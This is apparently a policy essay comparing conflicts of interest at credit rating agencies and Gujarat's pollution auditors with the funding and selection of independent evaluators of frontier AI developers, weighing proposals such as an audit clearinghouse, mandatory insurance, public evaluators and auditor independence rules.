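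Issuers can shop for ratings only where they can suppress the ones they reject. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) points out that this is hard with ordinary American corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P rate almost all of them whether or not the company pays, and they can work from its public accounts. The creator of a structured product, however, could prevent a rating by withholding the details of the underlying loans.

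### Tests on real ratings

S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap as something close to an experiment, comparing the two agencies' grades on the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, S&P's grades rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in company finances can't explain this, because Moody's was grading the same bonds throughout.

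The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year at the time, or more than $222,000 in 2010 money. S&P's listed fee for most corporate bonds in 2008 was up to 0.0425% of the sum borrowed. The saving and the fee come from different decades, but they suggest that even a slightly better grade could repay the fee within a year. S&P's grades rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, as we would expect if there were a conflict of interest.

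*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable account of the same change. After agencies began charging issuers, they predicted defaults more accurately and earlier than agencies that still charged investors. One plausible reason is that they could use more information, since Becker and Milbourn note that agencies take account of a company's confidential information only if the company is paying them. Companies with good private news have the most reason to share it, so grades could have become both higher and more accurate. Both accounts may be partly right, since an agency can learn more from a client and still give it a higher grade than the evidence supports.

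Becker and Milbourn studied what happened when Moody's and S&P faced a stronger competitor. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. If competition improved ratings, those from Moody's and S&P should have become more accurate where Fitch grew fastest.

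Their grades became higher and less informative instead. When Fitch's share was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) larger, company ratings were 0.19 notches higher, as if one company in five had moved up a notch. Comparing each company with itself over time, and allowing for changes in its accounts, reduced this to about one in nine. For individual bonds it was one in 17. The loss of accuracy looks more serious. In one of Becker and Milbourn's estimates, companies rated speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

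Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries that were hard to judge. If so, company accounts should also have become worse at predicting default in those industries, but they did not. Ratings shopping can't explain the result either, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all the bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably left the two older agencies with less future income to protect.

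*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined this effect using the same measure of competition and did not confirm it. Becker and Milbourn mention a study in which insurance companies' ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that previously had one agency. The evidence on competition is therefore mixed, and it gives little support to the hope that adding raters alone will make ratings stricter.

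The third set of tests comes from the mortgage market. He, Qian and Strahan (2010), in *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market*, compared securities sold by large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006. Agencies rated a larger share of each large issuer's deal AAA, which left a thinner layer of lower tranches to absorb losses. When the market fell, prices dropped further for the large issuers' securities, including the AAA tranches. The difference was concentrated in securities issued during the boom, from 2004 to 2006.

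A companion paper, *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that in those same years large issuers had to pay a higher initial interest rate than small ones on tranches with similar grades. Some buyers evidently doubted the ratings, as the sophisticated investors do in the model by Bolton and colleagues, but this did not protect buyers who relied on the letter grade alone.

Neither paper can establish the agencies' motives, and the agencies may have honestly missed ways in which large issuers differed from small ones. But there is no obvious reason why honest mistakes would favour the clients who bring the most business. That pattern and the rise in S&P's grades after 1974 are the best evidence that payment distorted ratings. The distortion was a fraction of a notch in corporate bonds, but the consequences were much worse in mortgage securities, where clients were larger, products were more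 complex and issuers could hide the grades they rejected.

### The case for issuer-pays

By 2007 agencies had been charging issuers for more than thirty years, and their corporate ratings had mostly ranked companies well. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2003 study in which Covitz and Harrison found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. Mandel, writing for PPI, a Washington think tank, credits the system with giving investors around the world a common standard of comparison, and asks whether it might offer lessons for the safety certification of new products.

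Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* presents a model in which concern for reputation leads agencies to give sound ratings even though issuers pay. They accept that some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal the ratings they buy. But they put more of the blame on regulators, who wrote ratings into banking rules and so created demand for high grades whether or not anyone believed them.

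Losing its reputation can destroy a dishonest firm, as it did the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron. Nothing similar happened to the credit agencies after 2008, although their failure was far larger. In the reputation models, investors abandon an agency they have caught inflating ratings. An insurer that needed recognised ratings to satisfy its regulator couldn't easily do that, and the other two large agencies had made much the same mistakes.

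Charging investors instead also creates problems. Agencies had relied on investors' subscriptions until cheap photocopying let readers share the ratings for free. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research which found that investor-funded ratings can lean towards the positions clients already hold, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated shareholders. A fund that owns a bond doesn't want to see it downgraded. Raymond McDaniel of Moody's made this point in an October 2007 memo to himself, writing that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*).

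Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that ratings shopping inflates grades but doubts that ending issuer-pays would make them accurate. Even an agency with no reason to favor issuers needs an incentive to spend money on good analysis. Agencies also sell other services to the companies they rate. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports that Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and $1.2 billion from other services. A client unhappy with its grade can cancel those services even if the rating fee is fixed.

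These defences show that ratings can remain useful in some markets even when issuers pay for them. The corporate bond market had thousands of issuers, audited public accounts and agencies that published ratings whether or not the company wanted them. Where few of those conditions held, as with CDOs, reputation was a much weaker protection.

### Government ratings, where fees mattered less

Sovereign ratings met some of those conditions, since most of the economic data is public and a government can't block its grade, but they failed too. Fees played a smaller part in those failures, though commercial motives do affect sovereign ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined the grades that four agencies gave governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher grades after Fitch had gained market share, and lower grades after gains by DBRS, a smaller agency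 originally from Canada. Competition for business may have influenced sovereign grades, then, but not always in the same direction. Competition does not explain why agencies cut so many governments' grades late and within a few months of each other.

### How few clients an AI evaluator has

An evaluator of frontier AI models has fewer possible clients than any credit agency. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in 2026, and only some of them buy outside tests. Losing one such client could cost a small testing company much of its income.

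An evaluator with four clients is under far more pressure to be lenient than the same evaluator, with the same staff and principles, would be with a thousand. In a variation on the earlier calculation, suppose that its clients are of equal size, that an unfavourable report loses it the client concerned, and that a lenient report, if discovered, loses it all of them. With four clients, an unfavourable report costs it a quarter of its income, so leniency is more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. With a thousand clients, leniency is more profitable only if that chance is below 0.1%. Grants, government contracts and work for other industries lower the threshold, and a developer won't necessarily drop an evaluator over one critical report.

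The chance that a bad evaluation is discovered may also be low. Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) applies the theory of financial "gatekeepers", such as auditors and rating agencies, to firms that check AI systems. She notes that reputation fails to discipline gatekeepers when a single client's fees outweigh it, or when the market can't see that the gatekeeper has failed. A bond eventually pays or defaults, but a model that an evaluator wrongly called safe may never cause a visible disaster. If it does, investigators may struggle to tell whether the test was careless or the danger was impossible to foresee. Many evaluators are also new and have had little time to build a reputation they would be afraid to lose.

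Some pressures discourage lenient ratings. Langenbucher's point about single clients applies less to a nonprofit whose donors pay for candour, because it could lose those donors if it published a lenient report. Researchers often join such organisations because they worry about AI, and may leave if managers soften their findings. But these motives resemble the pride that credit analysts took in their work, and former Moody's employees testified that after the company went public, such pride counted for less and revenue and market share for more.

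### Who pays AI evaluators in 2026

Two of the best-known evaluators refuse payment from the companies they examine. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, audited Google DeepMind in 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, said it "didn't take any compensation for this work". AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free credits for running models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

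METR similarly takes no compensation for evaluations, according to the profile *METR*, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access to models and computing power. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and has written that she sold all her shares in the company to minimize any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. Rules about an organisation's income do not cover such personal ties, which matter because many evaluators once worked for developers.

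Other testers do accept money. The table combines these policies with what OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute.

| Evaluator | Money from AI developers | Help in kind from AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| AVERI | None from frontier companies or their executives | Credits from six companies |
| METR | None for evaluations | Model access and computing power |
| Google DeepMind's testers (Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis) | Payment for their time | Models before release |
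| OpenAI's testers | Varies; OpenAI listed METR and two government bodies as having no financial ties to it | Credits and models before release |
| Auditors for the AIUC-1 certificate | Applicants usually pay | The applicant's product and internal records |

The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as customers of the new and growing commercial assessment industry. Large accounting firms also offer AI audits, and Langenbucher warns that conflicts of interest are especially acute when a gatekeeper earns consulting fees from the company it checks. An accounting firm could earn far more by helping a developer install AI across its business than by auditing the developer's safety, which would give the firm a reason not to upset the developer.

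In September 2026 the White House and several large AI companies agreed to an accord calling for outside auditors or evaluators to check developers' safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore satisfy it by hiring a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review, or by agreeing to a scope narrow enough to leave out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms like hers, but her description of the gap is specific and easy to check against the accord.

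### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test a model before release. The developer can stop the evaluator's work by withdrawing access, as effectively as a bank could stop Moody's work by no longer paying for it.

METR's first projects with developers show how one-sided such terms can be. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude was informal pilot work and should not count as auditing. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it. METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and had no formal assurance that its results would affect the models' release. An organisation in that position needs to keep the developer's goodwill to get better terms next time.

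Access differs from a fee in some ways that favour honesty. It can't be paid out as salary, and it is of little use to a nonprofit that can't report its findings truthfully. Once a model is on sale, evaluators can buy ordinary access, and METR tests models independently after release. The developer has the most control over tests before release and tests of a model's inner workings, which outsiders also can't repeat.

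Computing credits fall between access and cash. Testing an AI agent on long tasks can require a lot of computing, which an evaluator without credits would have to buy. AVERI accepts credits from six companies, so losing one company's support would probably harm it less than losing a sole donor would. But the sponsors can't fully replace one another, because credits from Microsoft don't pay for a test of Claude on Anthropic's own systems.

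### Exposure and proven distortion

No study has yet shown that an AI evaluator gave a developer a better result because of money or access. Researchers who studied credit ratings had thousands of grades on a common scale, a change in who paid, and later defaults or price falls. AI evaluators publish few results, test for different dangers and rarely use grades. So nobody can yet compare paid and unpaid evaluators on the same models, as Jiang and colleagues did for Moody's and S&P on the same bonds, or check whether large clients get better results than small ones.

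The absence of such studies is only weak evidence that evaluators are unbiased, because most of the information needed to detect bias is confidential. Assurances from developers and testers don't settle the question either. Jie He and colleagues found signs of favouritism at the credit agencies only by comparing many deals after the market had collapsed.

Rating shopping is probably rare among AI developers at present. Most testers have their own specialities, so a developer can't easily switch testers for a better result on the same question, the way an issuer might choose between Moody's and Fitch. But it can still choose which subjects to have tested, which is more like choosing the scope of an audit, and it can choose which results to publish within the limits of its agreements.

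AI developers could shop for a favourable rating much more easily if several raters offered the same certificate. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically choose and pay their certifier under the leading proposals for independent verification organisations, including the FRONTIER Act now before the US House. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations.

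Suppose all five certifiers are honest, each has a 10% chance of mistakenly passing a developer that should fail, and their mistakes are independent. If such a developer can apply to all five in turn and keep its failures private, its chance of getting at least one pass rises from 10% to 41%.

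## Ways to choose and pay raters independently

A regulator could prevent that kind of shopping by assigning each developer a certifier. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI developers. The US Senate voted in 2010 to assign credit agencies to structured products, but the final law replaced the plan with a study. The best evidence on assignment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the regulator let economists run a new system alongside the old one.

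### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and report to the state's pollution control board. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and the board could decertify any who filed false reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure. But in interviews for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), auditors and plant representatives said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

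The economists took 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and moved about half of them, picked at random, to a new system for two years. It changed four things:

- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
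- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. For soot and dust, those auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share to roughly 5%.

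In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the new system did not get its result by attracting more honest auditors. The firms had the same staff and principles in both cases, but only the plants that had hired them could drop them.

Plants that faced honest auditors also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends heavily on a few extreme readings at plants in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it by almost half. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

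The board's penalties explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Honest reports therefore changed plants' behaviour where the board was likely to act on them. An AI index carries no such penalties, so a more independent one might rate developers more accurately without changing what they do.

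### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Some evidence suggests that the re-checks and the accuracy pay helped. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped just as accuracy pay began, after falling throughout the first year. Firms that the colleges had recently re-checked also became more accurate at plants that had hired them. But the economists did not randomize either comparison, and other things may have changed at the same time.

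The parts also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and an occasional re-check would be a weak deterrent. An assigned auditor paid less than the cost of sampling would have to invent readings or lose money. And if nobody checked the readings, a well-paid auditor could keep the money and write whatever the plant wanted. Duflo and colleagues therefore doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much.

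Plants can still pay for their audits under such a system. When Gujarat's board extended random assignment across the state in 2015, it had plants pay a fixed fee and used software to choose the auditors, so that neither the auditors nor the board's officials could influence the assignments. A plant has little leverage over its auditor if it can't choose or dismiss the auditor or change the fee.

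The test lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers could eventually collude with auditors. The old system was also so corrupt that almost any serious reform might have improved it. There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results, so assignment would probably improve their accuracy by much less. The economists tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. Re-checking a frontier AI model would cost far more, but missing a serious danger would also do far more harm.

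### The attempt to assign credit agencies

In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that the banks that created structured products should no longer choose which agency rated them. The text of his amendment is an appendix to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011). A new board, made up mostly of investors' representatives, would have chosen the agency for each product's first rating, without considering the bank's preference. The board was to examine methods such as a lottery or rotation, and could give more work to agencies with better records. An agency could refuse an assignment if it explained why in writing. The bank would still have paid the agency, but only a fee that the SEC judged reasonable.

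The Senate passed the amendment in May 2010, but rating agencies opposed it. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that Congress completed that July, required the SEC to study the idea for two years, then adopt Franken's system unless it decided that another would serve investors better. Manns (2013), in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform*, points out that this wording gave the SEC almost complete freedom, since any regulator will say that its decision serves investors.

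In a December 2012 report, according to the law firm Orrick, the SEC weighed three options: assigning agencies, changing an existing disclosure programme, and paying agencies differently. It recommended a roundtable. The disclosure programme was meant to let agencies that a bank had not hired see the data behind a deal and publish unsolicited ratings. It seems to have achieved little. In *Ratings Agencies in the Crosshairs*, published on JD Supra, a lawyer writes that he knows of no unsolicited rating since the financial crisis, only some critical commentary. He describes the search for an alternative to issuer-pays as desultory, with little movement in over a decade.

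The SEC objected that banks could still shop for ratings under assignment, because Franken's amendment let them buy extra ratings after the assigned one. But the amendment also required a bank to say publicly which of its ratings came from the assigned agency, which weakens the objection, since an investor could have compared an assigned A with a purchased AAA. The SEC also worried that some agencies would stay out of the system, or that it would leave the market much as it was. The three largest agencies had issued about 94% of outstanding ratings of structured products, so even a lottery would have chosen mostly among those three.

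Manns raises a more serious problem, which is that a lottery removes the reward for pleasing a bank without adding any reward for being right. It could also guarantee an income to every recognised agency, including careless ones. Gujarat solved this by re-checking auditors' readings and paying for accuracy, but it had an answer to compare with each reading within days, while a mortgage bond may take years to default. Manns cites an estimate by the law professor John Coffee that an agency might need a decade or more to build a reliable record of accuracy. Agencies' records also looked reasonably good until just before the 2008 crash.

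The board could have judged agencies sooner by comparing them with one another, but that would have encouraged them to repeat what the others said. Manns also doubts any single official test of accuracy, because agencies would build their methods around it and might all miss the same danger. He has proposed that an independent board choose agencies through competitive bids, with a fee on investors covering the cost. That board would still need some measure of past performance to compare the bids.

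The proposal also lacked a strong sponsor inside government. The SEC's new office for overseeing credit rating agencies had about 25 staff, and the SEC had dozens of other rules to write under the same law. In January 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress, counted seven alternative ways of paying the agencies, but none was in use and most lacked detail.

A smaller reform did go through in 2008, when Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement under which the agencies would collect fees up front, so that they could earn something even if a bank disliked the grade. But the bank could still take its next deals elsewhere, and if it brought dozens a year, the fees from those deals were worth far more to an agency than the fee for the current one.

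### Charging the people who rely on ratings

Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, regards the issuer-pays model as the main cause of inflated ratings, ahead of the regulations that protected the big agencies from competition. If he is right, agencies that investors pay should give better ratings. Several economists have tested this on company ratings. Strobl and Xia found that S&P gave higher grades than Egan-Jones, a small agency funded by investors, and that the gap was wider where S&P had more business at stake. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) found that Moody's was slower than Rapid Ratings, another investor-funded agency, to downgrade companies heading for default, though Moody's grades were more stable.

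Xia (2014) found that an investor-funded competitor can also improve the agencies that issuers pay. After Egan-Jones began rating a company, S&P's ratings of it responded more to changes in its credit risk. Becker and Milbourn had found the opposite effect when Fitch gained market share, perhaps because the two competitors earn money differently. Fitch could take S&P's clients, while Egan-Jones did not compete for them but could embarrass S&P by downgrading a company first. An unsolicited AI index could put similar pressure on testers that developers hire, if both examined the same thing.

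These comparisons involve companies with public accounts, so they say less about structured products or about AI models before release.

Investor-funded agencies have stayed small because most investors would rather let someone else pay. Suppose a careful analysis of a bond costs $100,000 and saves each of the bond's thousand holders $1,000. Together they would save $1 million, but no single holder would buy the analysis, and each does best by waiting for another to pay and then reading the result. A compulsory fee on bond sales would solve this, and some of the proposals Manns reviews include one. Somebody must then decide which agencies receive the money. If investors decide, few have reason to study the agencies' records closely, since each has so little at stake.

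Large investors have the means to judge ratings, but they have conflicts of their own. They make money by knowing things that other investors don't, so they have little reason to fund analysis that everyone can read. Manns also cites Coffee's view that institutional investors often prefer inflated ratings. A pension fund allowed to hold only highly rated bonds can buy a riskier, higher-paying one if an agency grades it generously. If the bond fails, the fund's managers can blame the agency.

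Business customers of AI developers would have similar reasons to want a good grade. A bank that has built its customer service around one model doesn't want a rater to fail that model, because replacing it would be expensive. A passing grade also helps the bank's managers defend their choice of supplier. The people most at risk from a catastrophic misuse of AI may not be customers. If customers paid for ratings, raters would no longer depend on developers for income, but they still wouldn't be answerable to the public.

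### Changing raters every few years

A rotation rule limits how long a rater can serve the same client. Because the client must leave anyway, the rater has less to lose by offending it in the last year. The next rater may also expose mistakes that the first rater would have preferred to leave alone.

The European Union adopted a narrow version of rotation in 2013. It covers new re-securitisations, which are products built from other structured products and include most CDOs. An agency may rate those backed by the same originator's assets for up to four years. It must then stop for as long as it had been rating them, up to a maximum of four years. Small agencies are exempt, and the rule lapses if at least four agencies each rate more than a tenth of re-securitisations. The European Commission had wanted rotation for a much wider range of ratings. By 2013, banks were creating few new re-securitisations,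 so there is little evidence of whether the rule works.

The old system in Gujarat shows the risk of relying on rotation alone. No firm there could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet 29% of readings were false. Plants still chose their next auditor, so they could replace one lenient firm with another, and auditors who wanted that work had good reason to be known for leniency.

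Frequent changes also waste what evaluators have learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. This probably applies to frontier AI, because an evaluator has to learn how a developer trains, monitors and restricts its models. There may also be no qualified replacement. A four-year limit would do little good if only two organisations could test a model for some danger and one of them had just reached its limit.

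### A clearinghouse for AI audits

Most of the AI proposals change either who selects the rater or what the rater stands to lose. The developer would still pay the rater under most of them.

| Proposal | Who selects the rater | Who pays | What the rater loses by being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Accreditation |
| Mandatory insurance | The developer chooses its insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer's own money, up to the policy limit |
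| Public evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | Credibility and political support |
| Independence rules for private auditors | The developer, on standard terms | Usually the developer | Reputation and accreditation |
| Equivalent of an audit committee | People independent of the managers | The developer | Reputation and future work |

The clearinghouse is the closest to the Gujarat system. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, September 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. Fees from developers that chose to take part would fund the system. As in Gujarat after 2015, the industry would pay for audits, but a developer could not pick its auditor.

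The optional fee is a weakness because developers could stay out if they expected a bad report or disliked the cost. Around 30% of the plants in the Gujarat trial filed no audit in a given year, although the law required one and the board could close plants that didn't comply. Duflo and colleagues found signs that these included especially dirty plants. Participation in a voluntary system would probably depend on what developers got in return, such as easier access to government contracts.

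Random assignment also needs auditors who can replace one another. The 42 audit firms in the first year of the Gujarat trial all made the same standard measurements. A lottery among today's AI testers would change little because they specialize. The clearinghouse would have to build a larger pool of testers, and Garcia and Siegel Singh want it to fund new entrants. Until then, it could still negotiate fees and access, so that a tester's next job did not depend on the developer's goodwill.

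A developer may have good reasons to reject an auditor, for instance if the auditor's staff recently worked for a competitor. Just as Franken's amendment let agencies refuse work, the clearinghouse could let developers object if they give reasons, and then choose the replacement itself. If developers could object without giving reasons, they could reject every strict auditor until they got a lenient one.

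The Gujarat results suggest that government oversight of the auditors should include re-checks. A second team could repeat a random sample of tests on the same version of a model. The clearinghouse would have to ask developers to preserve that version and give both teams the same access. Re-checks would catch careless or invented test results, but they would not reveal whether the test was a good measure of danger.

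### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers recommends compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to certifiers that developers choose and pay. An insurer must judge how dangerous a developer is before setting a price, and it loses its own money if it judges too leniently. The Institute for Law and AI adds that insurers still want to reduce risk after selling a policy, since every accident they prevent saves them a payout. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and install devices that monitor how their customers drive.

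Insurance gives the rater a direct reason to be accurate, which addresses the flaw Manns found in a lottery. A developer could still shop for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that won business by ignoring dangers would eventually have to pay for the resulting losses.

This arrangement works best when losses are frequent and moderate. A car insurer sees thousands of crashes a year and can check its prices against them. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion. Its expected yearly cost is $1 million if the yearly chance of a full payout is one in a thousand, but $20 million if the chance is one in fifty. With no past disasters to count, an insurer could defend either estimate, and competition for customers would favour the lower one. The agencies that rated CDOs had a similar problem.

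The policy limit also distorts the insurer's incentives. On a $1 billion policy, an accident that does $1 billion of damage costs the insurer as much as one that does $100 billion. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to prefer a safeguard against the larger accident over an equally effective safeguard against the smaller one. A higher limit would help, but insurers have limited capital, and some have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

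Insurers also can't tell which AI models their business customers use or whether the controls those customers describe exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurance against hacking took about twenty years to mature, and in that time insurers learned to charge for the risk but not to reduce it or verify customers' security. A law that required frontier developers to buy insurance could also require them to open their records to the insurer. The insurer would then probably hire specialists to examine the models, so the quality of its judgment would depend on the same small group of testers.

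Trout (2024) proposes replacing the insurer with the government. Developers that train models above a certain size would have to pay the government a fee based on the risk they create, and the government would cover the damage from a disaster. A government can cover much larger losses than an insurer can, and it can raise the fee to discourage dangerous work. It would still have to estimate a risk with no track record, under pressure from the companies paying the fee. Trout accepts that the financial argument for government cover fails for threats to human survival, because no government could pay for those either.

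### Public evaluators

A public evaluator doesn't need fees or future contracts from developers. If the law gives it a right of access, it doesn't need their goodwill either. The American and British institutes described earlier don't rely on developers for income, but they still work mostly by agreement with them.

A public rater can face political pressure instead of commercial pressure. During the euro crisis, European politicians considered funding a public credit rating agency to compete with the American ones. Manns expected investors to distrust it because it might favour companies that governments liked. Governments may not be neutral about AI developers either, since they buy the developers' models and want domestic companies to succeed. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have also exposed US federal agencies to more partisan influence, which is one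 reason they prefer private auditors under government oversight to a purely public system.

In the years after the crash, the SEC's most prominent action against a rating agency targeted Egan-Jones, the smallest agency and a vocal critic of both issuer-pays and the SEC. The SEC accused it of misstating its experience in an application, which may well have deserved punishment. But Manns notes that the SEC had done little about the large agencies, and some observers suspected retaliation. A public evaluator of AI would be easier to trust if it published its criteria and applied them to every developer on the same schedule.

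Public institutes might do the most good by rechecking private tests. The colleges in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings, but every auditor knew that any reading might be repeated. An institute with too few staff to examine every model could still repeat a random sample of the tests and publish how often the results agreed.

### Independence rules for private auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect private auditors to carry out most audits and propose rules to protect their independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor, and people moving between developers and auditors would face a cooling-off period. Brundage and his co-authors also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them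 less dependent on the companies they examine. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a stake in how auditors are paid.

Dodd-Frank imposed similar rules on credit agencies. An agency must announce when an analyst leaves to join a company whose debt the agency rates, and must review the past year's ratings of that company for signs of favouritism. Manns thinks such rules deal with the worst abuses but not the underlying problem of what agencies are paid to do. A register of conflicts has the same limitation, because disclosing that a developer provides a third of an auditor's income doesn't make the auditor need that money any less.

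A cap on income from any one client goes further. European rules for financial auditors require extra safeguards when one large client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for three years running. An AI auditor would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, even if all paid the same. That would be hard because few frontier developers buy outside tests. A firm that specializes in AI would therefore need grants, government contracts or customers in other industries. A large accounting firm would meet the cap easily, so the cap would have to count consulting fees as well as audit fees.

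Cooling-off periods also make it harder to find qualified auditors in a small field. A two-year ban would keep developers' former staff out of auditing while their knowledge was fresh. A narrower rule could bar them only from auditing their former employer. Either rule would also have to cover shares in that employer, which an auditor could otherwise keep after the waiting period ended.

Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the accountants of US public companies since 2002. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also do the re-checks that most of the other proposals leave to someone else. Its value would depend on whether it would shut out a leading auditor in a field with only a few.

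Langenbucher has proposed an AI equivalent of the audit committee. In a US public company, a committee of independent directors hires, pays and supervises the outside auditor, so managers can't officially dismiss one who questions their figures. A similar committee at an AI developer could choose safety evaluators and receive their full findings before managers edit them. It could be set up quickly and would not need a large pool of auditors.

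But the company would still be choosing its own rater. Dodd-Frank also required independent directors to fill at least half of each credit agency's board, and Manns found little reason to be confident that they would make a difference. Directors of a public company also have a duty to its shareholders, who usually want accurate accounts because false ones could cost them money. Shareholders have less reason to want a strict safety evaluation if it would delay a profitable model and most of the danger would fall on other people.

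## What a grade measures and whether it can be checked

A rater that is independent of the party it rates can still publish a wrong grade. The credit agencies' grades on mortgage securities depended on estimates that nobody could make precisely, and small errors in those estimates led to large errors in the grades.

### How small errors become large ones

A bank might pool two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default and sell two tranches. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the two defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing (10% of 10%). If the bonds always default together, perhaps because both borrowers depend on the same factory, the chance is 10%, and the senior tranche is no safer than either bond.

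Most real cases lie in between. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) describes them with a default correlation, which is 0 when defaults are independent and 1 when they always coincide. In this example, the senior tranche's risk is 1% plus 9% times the correlation. A correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8%, and 0.5 gives 5.5%. So an analyst who knows each bond's risk exactly but wrongly assumes that defaults are independent can miss most of the senior tranche's risk.

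Banks could also repackage the junior tranche, which has a 19% chance of failing if the defaults are independent. A bank can pool it with an identical junior tranche from another pair of bonds and divide the payments again. The new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches do, which happens 3.6% of the time if all four bonds are independent. Under that assumption, it is safer than any of the original bonds, even though it is built from the riskiest parts of two deals. If all four bonds default together, its risk of failing is still 10%.

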